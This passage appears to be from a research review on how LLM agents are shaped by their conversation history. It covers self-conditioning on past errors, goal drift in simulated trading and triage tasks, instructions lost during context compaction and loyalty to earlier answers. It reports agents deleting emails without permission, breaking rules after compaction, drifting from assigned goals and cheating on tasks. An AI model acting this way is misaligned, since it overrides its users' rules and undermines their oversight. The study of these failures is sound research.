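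Cheng and colleagues used only problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the losses would probably be smaller on easier problems. Their results probably differ from the running-sum results because the histories contained different things. Sinha and colleagues planted bare totals from earlier turns, which a model could ignore by adding up the words again. Cheng and colleagues supplied a complete line of reasoning about the current problem and told the model to examine it. If this difference is the reason, a thinking agent could be unaffected by old mistakes and still get stuck on a bug it has just failed to fix.

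Length does not explain this kind of damage either. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested small coding models and found that including a model's own failed program in the prompt lowered performance by 6.1 percentage points, while a comparable amount of code from solved examples of other tasks did not lower it. The examples were correct and also came from other tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. The disadvantage disappeared at 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

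### Which part of a task fails

A single score per turn can hide that an agent is failing at only one part of its job. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored several parts of a task separately within the same runs. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, kept a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The history contained the model's own answers, including its mistakes.

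Across 20 runs, the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Copying and adding went wrong in less than 0.5% of steps, with no clear increase over time. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. The chance per step of a first error rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

Part of this rise came from harder questions. A code can only return after 150 or 300 steps if the run is already that long, and the model missed 28 of 160 such repeats in the second half. It was no worse at spotting repeats from 5 or 40 steps back than it had been earlier. But it also wrongly reported 39 of 3,740 new codes as duplicates after step 200, compared with 1 of 3,860 before. By then it had seen many more codes that it could confuse with a new one. Serval could not separate the effects of time, context length and the number of codes to remember.

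Self-conditioning doesn't seem to explain the whole rise. When Serval counted only steps that followed an error-free history, duplicate errors still became more frequent, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. This result is suggestive, but it is based on only eight errors.

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count now failed in all 20 runs, and in all 20 when he repeated the experiment on a second computer, but he detected no effect on copying or adding. The total context at step 100 was only about 14% longer than before. A shorter block listing the codes already seen also broke the count in every run, and did so sooner, so the amount of added text cannot be the main reason for the failures. A list of made-up codes in the same format disrupted the count about as much as the real list. This may mean that the layout of the prompt mattered more than its relevance,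 but the comparison was inconclusive.

In another experiment, Serval let the model work normally for about 100 steps and then added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning as Sinha and colleagues measured it, because the model still added 1 correctly at each later step, so turn accuracy would show no new errors. Serval compared each count with the true one and so marked every later line as wrong. In a record that lists only wrong answers, one persistent mistake can look the same as a growing tendency to make mistakes.

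When the program stated the true count before each record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. With the irrelevant text present, the model miscounted within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs without reminders, in 19 with neutral text of the same length, and in none with reminders. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, 8 stayed correct for at least five steps, and 4 of those later failed again.

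Repeating the rules of the task did not work as well as stating the count. When the full rules appeared before each record, the model still made a duplicate error within 25 steps in all eight test runs. This suggests reminding an agent often of the facts it must carry forward, such as how many phones are left in stock, if the surrounding program tracks them reliably. However, Serval's evidence comes from one small model and a very simple count.

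### Requests that arrive in pieces

In conversation, people often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects models. They split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as coding, database queries and arithmetic into fragments. One arithmetic problem about making snowballs became five fragments: the question, the occasion, the number made per hour, the number needed and the rate at which they melt. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one fragment per turn.

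Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in fragments over several messages than when the model received it all at once. Two thinking models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. When the fragments were listed together in one message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss.

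Laban and colleagues ran each case ten times to separate ability from consistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, which is close to its best result, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% in conversation, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the task, but their results varied much more from run to run. Unreliability remained around 30 points even when GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were set to choose the most likely word each time.

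Their analysis of the conversations found that models often proposed a complete answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on that answer. Two attempted repairs help to show how much the earlier conversation matters. The table gives average scores on four tasks:

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
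| All fragments in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One fragment per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One fragment per turn, then a full restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each turn repeats all earlier fragments | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Even when the final message restated the whole request, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than it did on the single-message version. The main difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers.

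It is less clear that this loss in performance is drift. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and colleagues split the same instructions into two to eight fragments. The loss appeared with two fragments, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. The loss therefore seems to come from splitting the request at all, whereas gradual drift would grow with each turn.

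Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that the models are unreliable. They divide performance into understanding what the user wants and carrying it out:

$$P(R \mid C_t) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C_t)$$

Here $R$ is the response, $C_t$ the conversation so far and $I$ a possible intention. The first factor is the model's ability to do a clearly stated task, which they expect to stay stable. The second is its ability to infer the task from the conversation. They argue that models fail at this second step because models assume the user wants what a typical user would want and treat a lack of objection as agreement.

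To test this, Liu and colleagues placed a second model, a "mediator", between the user and the assistant to rewrite the conversation as one complete request. GPT-5.2's average score had fallen from 92.7 with full instructions to 48.5 in conversation, and the mediator raised it to 72.6. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking fell from 94.7 to 60.8 and rose to 81.9 with the mediator. The mediator also made results more consistent between runs. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6 in conversation and 73.9 with the mediator, but only 54.7 with an ordinary summary and 56.5 with a memory system.

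The mediator helps, but that doesn't settle the dispute. It sends the assistant only the rewritten request, so it clarifies what the user wants and removes the assistant's old replies at the same time. One of the rules the system derived for the mediator was to ignore those replies. We would therefore also expect the improvement if the old replies were causing the trouble. By the end of these conversations, the user has usually supplied all the necessary information, which models can use well when it arrives in a single message. Missing information can therefore explain why a model guesses wrong at turn 2, but not why it sticks to that guess at turn 6.

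A fair comparison must also account for the effect of rewording. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the same design to systems that search a collection of documents before answering. In 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with all of the user's messages so far, and unreliability rose by 47%. For some search methods, much of the loss also occurred when the fragments were given together in one message. They attribute that part of the loss to the rewording, which made the right documents harder to find.

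### Removing the model's own replies

Removing a model's replies while leaving the user's messages unchanged tests more directly whether the replies cause the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this with Laban's tasks and five models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when the request arrived in pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores fell by between 0.137 (Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B).

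Li and colleagues then took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering only about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the request. This suggests that, on balance, the models' own replies explain a modest part of that loss.

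The average change is small because large gains and losses partly cancel out. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call software functions but lowered them by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because earlier replies contained useful code. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average score by 0.149. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

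To test whether length mattered, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In a subset of 264 conversations, the short replacements raised scores by 0.069 and the long ones by 0.068. The benefit therefore came from removing the replies' content, since shortening the context made no measurable difference.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements had no effect. How recent a reply was barely predicted whether replacing it would help. Some of the improvements were probably luck, because the researchers had selected conversations with poor results and tried several edits on each. When they repeated 60 of the most influential edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three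 times. They also kept the user's messages fixed, whereas a real user would have reacted to a different reply.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer users' messages from 350 real chats of five to ten rounds. They gave the models different versions of the history and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers as good as or better than those produced with the full history. Keeping only the last exchange was also often enough. Omitting the replies reduced quality modestly, and deleting the entire history, including the user's messages, reduced it substantially.

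So little history sufficed partly because 36% of the users' messages could be answered without any of it. Most of the replies in these histories also came from the older models in the original chats, so the main comparison does not test how models respond to their own words. Huang and colleagues also tried histories containing each model's own replies, and omitting those replies often worked about as well as keeping them.

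### Errors that nobody planted

By editing a conversation history, researchers can prove that a certain kind of content changes what a model does next. To estimate how often an agent working alone produces that content, they need records of unedited runs, because in an edited history they choose how many errors to plant.

Huang and colleagues looked for "context pollution", meaning errors or habits that carry over from earlier replies. In one chat, a user asked for code using one method of plotting data and later for code using another. The model copied a setting from the first program into the second, where it caused a bug. A judge model found pollution in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses (14.3%) and in 59 of 150 conversations.

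Huang and colleagues then took the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and generated new responses. The judge found no pollution in any of them. The researchers conclude that the meaning of the replies matters more than their length. But the judge was checking for material carried over from the earlier replies, which had been removed, so the test could hardly have come out differently. The length comparison by Li and colleagues is stronger evidence because it measured whether the final answers were correct.

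To study agents, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated. The runs came from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, WebShop, a simulated online store, and GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools. They estimated that 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. These figures are rough because they judged the cases by hand without altering any histories, so an agent may have repeated a mistake simply because it couldn't solve that part of the task. They also read only failed runs, so the percentages don't show how often agents made similar mistakes and recovered.

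## Experiments on goals given at the start

A change of goal is often harder to establish than a wrong sum, as with the phone seller's price of 70 dollars. To measure goal drift, or movement away from the objective in the original instruction, researchers need a task in which each action clearly serves one goal or another. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built such a task around a simulated investment fund.

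### A fund with two rival goals

The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm called Apex Capital. Its system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context, gives it one of two goals, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each step, which represents a quarter of a year, the agent receives a budget and can buy and sell stocks. The stocks fall into two groups, one for each goal, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is pursuing.

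Meanwhile, the agent reads messages that push it toward the rival goal without ordering it to switch. An agent told to cut emissions might read news about competitors' profits or an email from a pension fund that needs higher returns. Arike and colleagues found that appeals to helpfulness, such as the argument that higher profits would help pension funds, worked better than blunt demands. If the agent gives in, it then reads news articles that praise its new strategy.

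They score drift by comparison with a run that contains no such messages. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in that run and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. *Inherited Goal Drift*, a follow-up by a different team, scores the portfolio at each step instead:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{aligned}_t - \text{misaligned}_t}{\text{total}_t}$$

The score runs from 0, when all the money serves the stated goal, to 1, when it all serves the rival. An agent with 700 of its 1,000 dollars in stocks that fit the goal and 300 in stocks that don't scores $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.3$. The first method adds up investments over the whole test, so an early lapse keeps counting, but under the second an agent can return to zero by selling the wrong stocks.

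Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They ran each setting with 20 seeds. A seed fixes a run's random choices, such as which messages the agent receives.

Simply stating the goal in the prompt did little to prevent drift over 30 steps of pressure. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. In the profit version, the two more capable models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted more than the other two. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other goal.

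Even with this stronger wording, most agents had trouble when the task required them to switch goals. The prompt told them to maximize profits until the firm's assets reached 5 billion dollars and then to minimize emissions, but they had to notice for themselves when the assets reached that level. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards. GPT-4o-mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps, even without hostile messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, the longest of which exceeded 100,000 tokens, though in the hardest setting it failed to sell a few stocks left over from the first phase.

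### Copying the record

A longer first phase moves the instruction further back, but it also adds more examples of the agent chasing profits to the history. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was then much lower for every model, except for Haiku's failure to sell old stocks. Distance from the instruction therefore explains little of the drift.

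The researchers next kept the incoming messages but replaced all the agent's replies and actions with a meaningless sentence. Agents drifted more as the number of nonsense replies grew, which suggests that they were continuing the pattern in the record. But an agent that copies nonsense can't trade, and so gets the maximum drift score. The test therefore shows that models copy the form of a record, but doesn't show that they adopt its goal. Models that drifted more in this test also tended to drift more in the original one, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

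In the third test, each model continued the other's record. GPT-4o-mini drifted less when continuing Sonnet's record than its own, and Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks when continuing GPT-4o-mini's. Most of the individual differences were again not significant, and Sonnet still did much better than GPT-4o-mini when both continued the same record, whichever record it was. Arike and colleagues conclude that pattern-matching is the main cause of drift, although they call the evidence from the nonsense test only suggestive.

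Pattern-matching can also keep an agent working toward its goal. If an agent makes good decisions early on under pressure, copying them later protects it from the hostile messages. But once the goal changes, copying the old decisions does harm. This harm resembles self-conditioning, except that the copied decisions were correct when the agent made them.

### Drift inherited from another model

Models released in 2025 resisted the hostile messages much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* reports results from ten seeds per experiment in the trading simulation, using a slightly clearer version of the stronger prompt. GPT-4o-mini drifted again over 30 steps, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift.

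The researchers then took one 30-step record in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had the newer models continue it for ten steps, as might happen when one agent hands its work to another. Several of them drifted too. All the runs started from the same record, so the ten seeds don't show how much the result depends on that record.

To test whether a model's own record could have a similar effect, the researchers had each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions and continued for 10 more. They didn't mention the change later in the context. Some models kept pursuing profits. The thinking version of Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". The researchers didn't repeat the test with another model's record of pursuing profits, so it's unclear whether it mattered that the record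 was the model's own.

Resistance to drift might depend on how firmly a model ranks the system prompt above user messages, a ranking that developers call the instruction hierarchy. A direct test put a demand for profits in the system prompt and then a demand for low emissions in a user message, with no other pressure.

| Model | Continuing GPT-4o-mini's record | After its own goal was reversed | Followed the system prompt over the user |
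|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Switched | In all 10 runs |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | Switched | In all 10 runs |
| Qwen3-235B | Took on the drift | Did not switch | Next most often |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Took on the drift | Switched | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Knew the goal, followed it imperfectly | Switched | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Inconsistent | Did not switch | Rarely |
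| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Knew the goal, followed it imperfectly | Usually switched | More often than without thinking |

Putting the system prompt ahead of the user's instructions is only weakly linked to resisting drift. Qwen3-235B was better than most models at prioritizing the system prompt but drifted readily, while the Gemini models obeyed the user but switched goals easily when the system prompt changed. Choosing between two explicit instructions seems to be a different skill from breaking with a long record of earlier behavior.

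### Is an unsold stock a sign of drift?

Much of the drift in these experiments consists of agents failing to sell stocks. *Inherited Goal Drift* runs its own goal-switching test, in which the agent minimizes emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then has ten steps to maximize profits. Among the newer models, only Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted noticeably after 16 steps of minimizing emissions. After 32 steps, the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did too.

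The models did worse when GPT-4o-mini had played the first phase and the ten steps after it. Only GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini consistently reached a score of zero with the 16-step phase, which had only five runs per model, and only GPT-5.1 did so with the 32-step phase.

Most of the other models recognized the new goal and invested new money accordingly but kept the old low-emission stocks. In one run, Qwen3-235B described two of its holdings as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

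An agent that never sells gets a higher, and therefore worse, score after a longer first phase even if its behavior is the same. Suppose it receives the same budget every quarter and prices never change. If it buys low-emission stocks for 16 quarters and then profitable ones for ten, 16/26 of its portfolio is in the wrong stocks, for a score of 0.62. If the first phase lasts 32 quarters, the score is 32/42, or 0.76. A higher score after the longer phase therefore doesn't prove that the longer history had a stronger effect on the agent's decisions.

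The researchers count unsold stocks as drift because the prompt told agents to put their entire budget, including earlier investments, into the right stocks. The same models had also recovered fully in other settings. But the prompt's wording clearly mattered for at least one model, GPT-5-mini. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, it consistently returned fully to the goal when the prompt included the sentence about earlier investments, but failed to do so when the sentence was left out. Including the sentence helped the other models slightly or not at all, and the standard Gemini did slightly worse with it.

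An unclear instruction can therefore explain GPT-5-mini's lapse but probably not most of the others. Arike and colleagues explicitly told their agents to sell high-emission stocks after the switch, but the agents still drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks.

A failure to follow an instruction is drift only if it depends on the preceding turns. To check this, researchers could give a fresh agent the same portfolio and prompt without the history. If it also kept the old stocks, the problem would be a constant reluctance to sell. Haiku may have had such a reluctance, since its score for unsold stocks did not clearly fall when filler replaced its history.

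In an emergency-room version of the experiment, the agent has fewer old decisions to undo. It orders a hospital queue and must put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they are, while complaints and patient deaths push it to put the sickest first. The drift score is the fraction of insured-uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient comes first. If one uninsured patient stands between two insured ones, one of the two pairs is in the wrong order and the score is 0.5.

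With five seeds per experiment, most of the newer models kept to the rule over 45 steps of pressure, but the standard Gemini and the thinking version of Claude did not. When the models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio. Patients also leave the queue when doctors see them, so some earlier mistakes disappear without any action by the agent. The rule is also a questionable baseline, since many people would think better of an agent that broke it for a dying patient.

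### When a summary drops the instruction

In the trading experiments, the goal stayed in the system prompt throughout. But a long-running agent can completely lose a rule that a user stated in conversation if the program compacts the agent's context into a summary that omits the rule.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule such as never emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was in the context. After one round of compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, often because it was the natural way to do the task. Losing the rule is enough to explain the violations, without any change in how the agents treat rules.

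In 81 compacted runs, agents broke the rule in 40% of the 63 cases where the summary had dropped it and in none of the 18 where the summary had kept it. Chen also edited the context for one model, GLM-5.1. It always obeyed the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when a summary omitted it, and restoring the rule to the same summary eliminated the violations. This is good evidence that the missing rule caused the violations, though the 5,900-token context is too short to rule out effects of length in long sessions.

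The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was. In a test with three models, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message but had no effect when it was in the system prompt, which the program did not summarize. Violations rose further with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026).

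Other researchers have measured how many rules survive compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens and also studied rules already present in coding records. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, used the compaction prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to compress the configuration files of 20 real agents. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating and also examined real coding sessions.

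| Study | Compacted text | Rules still present |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Histories with an inserted rule | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Coding records with their original rules | At most 28.6% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Configuration files, halved once | 53% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Configuration files, halved five times | 10% |
| Salle and colleagues | Programming tasks, first summary | About 69% |
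| Salle and colleagues | Programming tasks, tenth summary | About 36% |
| Salle and colleagues | Real coding sessions, one summary | 81% |

These rates depend heavily on the setup. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open-weight models and built some histories by joining more than a hundred separate chats, so the inserted rule had little to do with most of the text around it. Halving a file five times leaves only about 3% of its length. An agent that reloads its configuration file with every request, as Anthropic advises, would not lose those rules this way.

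Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT models often compacted 15 or more times per run at the lowest threshold, so they may be overrepresented among the later summaries. This could explain part of the apparent loss of rules between the first summary and the tenth.

In the real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest this happens because a model writing a summary keeps what the agent needs to continue. An agent can also rediscover much of its progress by rereading its files, but a rule may exist only in the conversation.

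Ordinary benchmarks can miss the loss of rules during compaction. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task scores, even though rules were disappearing. But the lost rules did not explain when agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

Summaries can also mislead an agent by presenting guesses as facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. But a reliable summary can be better than a full history. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models answered long series of easy questions. Over turns 21 to 100, they got 10% to 14% right with the full dialogue in context and 82% to 86% right with a verified summary of the current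 state.

### Lost and outweighed instructions

An agent that has lost an instruction behaves as if it had never received it, and the change can be sudden when compaction removes the instruction. An instruction can also remain in the context but have less influence than the material around it, perhaps because the model attends less to the system prompt. Protecting the instruction from compaction solves only the first problem. The agents that inherited GPT-4o-mini's drift did so even though the correct goal was in their context the whole time.

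In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) tried to separate the effects of lost and outweighed information in agents that played puzzle games. Removing the store that held the agent's plan raised the share of steps on which it abandoned the plan from 0% to 100%. But this result comes from two usable runs of one game, and it is unsurprising because the agent no longer had the plan to follow. The test of outweighed information was inconclusive because ordinary program code prevented the errors that the test was meant to detect.

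Wang and colleagues found both problems in an experiment where they asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for permission before deleting any. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before its context was compacted into a summary, but it deleted emails without permission afterwards in 30. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule, and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

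When the user repeated the rule immediately after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so most of the violations depended on the rule being absent. In the remaining 13, the agent deleted emails even though it had just read the rule. The summaries were the same as before, and at least one of them had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails.

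## Experiments on loyalty to earlier answers

An agent that repeats an earlier decision may only be continuing a pattern, without judging whether the decision is right, as in self-conditioning. In loyalty to earlier answers, the model reconsiders the question but favors its previous answer because that answer is its own. "Loyalty" here refers only to behavior, not feelings. Either process could explain why some models in the trading simulation kept pursuing profit after researchers reversed their goal, when the history they were given consisted of their own earlier actions.

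A model that merely copies should repeat an earlier answer regardless of whether it is correct or who the prompt says wrote it. If the model is instead loyal to its own answers, it should be less likely to repeat the same answer when the prompt credits it to someone else.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models questions with two possible answers, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. After the model answered, a second prompt gave it advice from another language model and asked for a final answer. In half the conditions, this prompt also showed the model its first answer; in the rest, "xx" replaced that answer, so the model had no record of its choice.

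The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could choose whether it agreed with the model, disagreed or gave no opinion. The prompt stated its accuracy as one of six levels from 50% to 100%. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When the adviser gave no opinion, Gemma never changed a visible answer.

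Some of the changes in the hidden condition were due to chance, because a model that can't see its first answer may randomly pick the other one the second time. The researchers therefore also measured confidence, using the probabilities the model gave to the two options. Seeing the first answer raised confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. That answer was a single letter given without any written reasoning, whereas an earlier answer can be good evidence if it came from a long calculation that the model can no longer see.

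Three further experiments narrow down the cause:

- To test for copying, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its real ones, so it was still reading the question.
- The model might trust anything in its context over facts it has to recall from training. But the bias was about as large when the questions concerned invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.
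- When the prompt credited the first answer to another language model, the bias disappeared. The rate of change was 31.3% with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible.

The third result is the best evidence for loyalty, but the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown. Gemma may have discounted the answer for that reason rather than because of whose it was.

### Overreaction to criticism

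The same experiments found an opposite bias. Bayes' rule says how far an adviser's disagreement should lower a model's confidence. If $p$ is the model's confidence in its first answer and $r$ is the adviser's accuracy, the new confidence should be

$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

Under Bayes' rule, a model that is 80% confident in its answer should drop to 63% and keep that answer when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, disagreement changed its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as the rule prescribes. In this example, a change of that size would lower its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Agreement changed its confidence only about 1.1 times as much as prescribed.

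When an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question disagreed with Gemma, Gemma switched its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. Such an adviser is no better than a coin toss, so its opinion should have had no effect.

The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was from the Bayesian value. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

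| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agreed | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagreed | −0.300 | 0.086 |

When the adviser disagreed with a visible answer, the two biases partly canceled out. An agent can therefore look fairly well calibrated under criticism while making two large errors in opposite directions. Which error is larger depends on the model. With the first answer visible, GPT-4o changed its answer 83.8% of the time when the adviser disagreed, while o1-preview, an early thinking model, did so 36.2% of the time. Both models still changed their answers less often overall when their first answers were visible.

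Criticism that contains no argument can still change a model's answer. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six models judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Asking "Are you sure?" and inviting the model to reconsider reversed 4% to 11% of the judgments, while telling the model it was wrong reversed 15.5% to 34%. Jittham reports that changes from right to wrong were about three times as common as changes from wrong to right. Those counts imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but the paper reports a drop of only 6.3, so the ratio is uncertain.

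A high confidence rating may mainly mean that a model will stand by its answer, so asking a model how sure it is would not reliably show whether it is right to do so. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models rate their confidence in an answer and later decide whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning first, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. Thinking models showed the same pattern.

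### The same position with different authors

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025) tested up to 19 models and found that their evaluations could favor the options they had first chosen. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models also judge the same action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested how much an answer's stated author matters by itself. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm, and recorded each model's preferred position on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with a sentence saying that the model itself, the user or another AI had previously chosen a different position. They counted the model as committed if it gave that position a higher probability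 than the one it originally preferred.

| Model | Credited to the model itself | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

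No model adopted the user's supposed position more often than its own. This is evidence against the view that models act mainly to please the user, since such a model should have been swayed by the user's opinion at least as much as by its own.

Much of the effect came from the word "your". In a smaller test with four models, GPT-4o committed in 80.6% of cases after reading "Note that your previous answer was" followed by the position. The rate fell to 13.3% when Wang and Koch removed "your" and to 24.2% when they removed only "Note that". For Qwen-3.7-Max, the effect depended only on "your". Neither change made much difference for the two GPT-5.4 models.

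The effect is much weaker in most of the newer models, but other prompts can still influence them. GPT-5.4 committed to the position in 12% of cases when the sentence described its own earlier answer, and in 85% when the prompt told it to consider the position. Following an instruction is more defensible than deferring to a supposed memory, but the prompt did not tell the model to adopt the position.

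The models never gave the planted answers, so the experiment measures how they respond to a claim about their past, which may differ from how they respond to an answer they really gave. The dilemmas also have no correct answers, so nobody can say how much weight an earlier opinion deserves. The comparison between authors avoids this second problem because the position is the same in each case.

### Escalation of commitment

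Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing plan because one has already invested in it. In a classic experiment, people gave more money to a company division that had done badly if they had chosen to fund it themselves than if someone else had made that choice.

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted this experiment for o4-mini, an OpenAI thinking model. The model played a financial executive who invested 10 million dollars in one of two divisions and, five years later, split another 20 million between them. In other runs, a predecessor had made the first investment.

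The model did not escalate its investment in its own earlier choice. After bad results, it gave the original division an average of 4.65 million dollars if it had made the first choice itself and 5.18 million if a predecessor had. After good results, it gave about 14 million in both cases. When the model advised another executive, it endorsed none of 500 plans to reinvest in a failing division. But it also endorsed only 12.6% of the plans to move the money elsewhere, so it may have been reluctant to approve anything after a loss.

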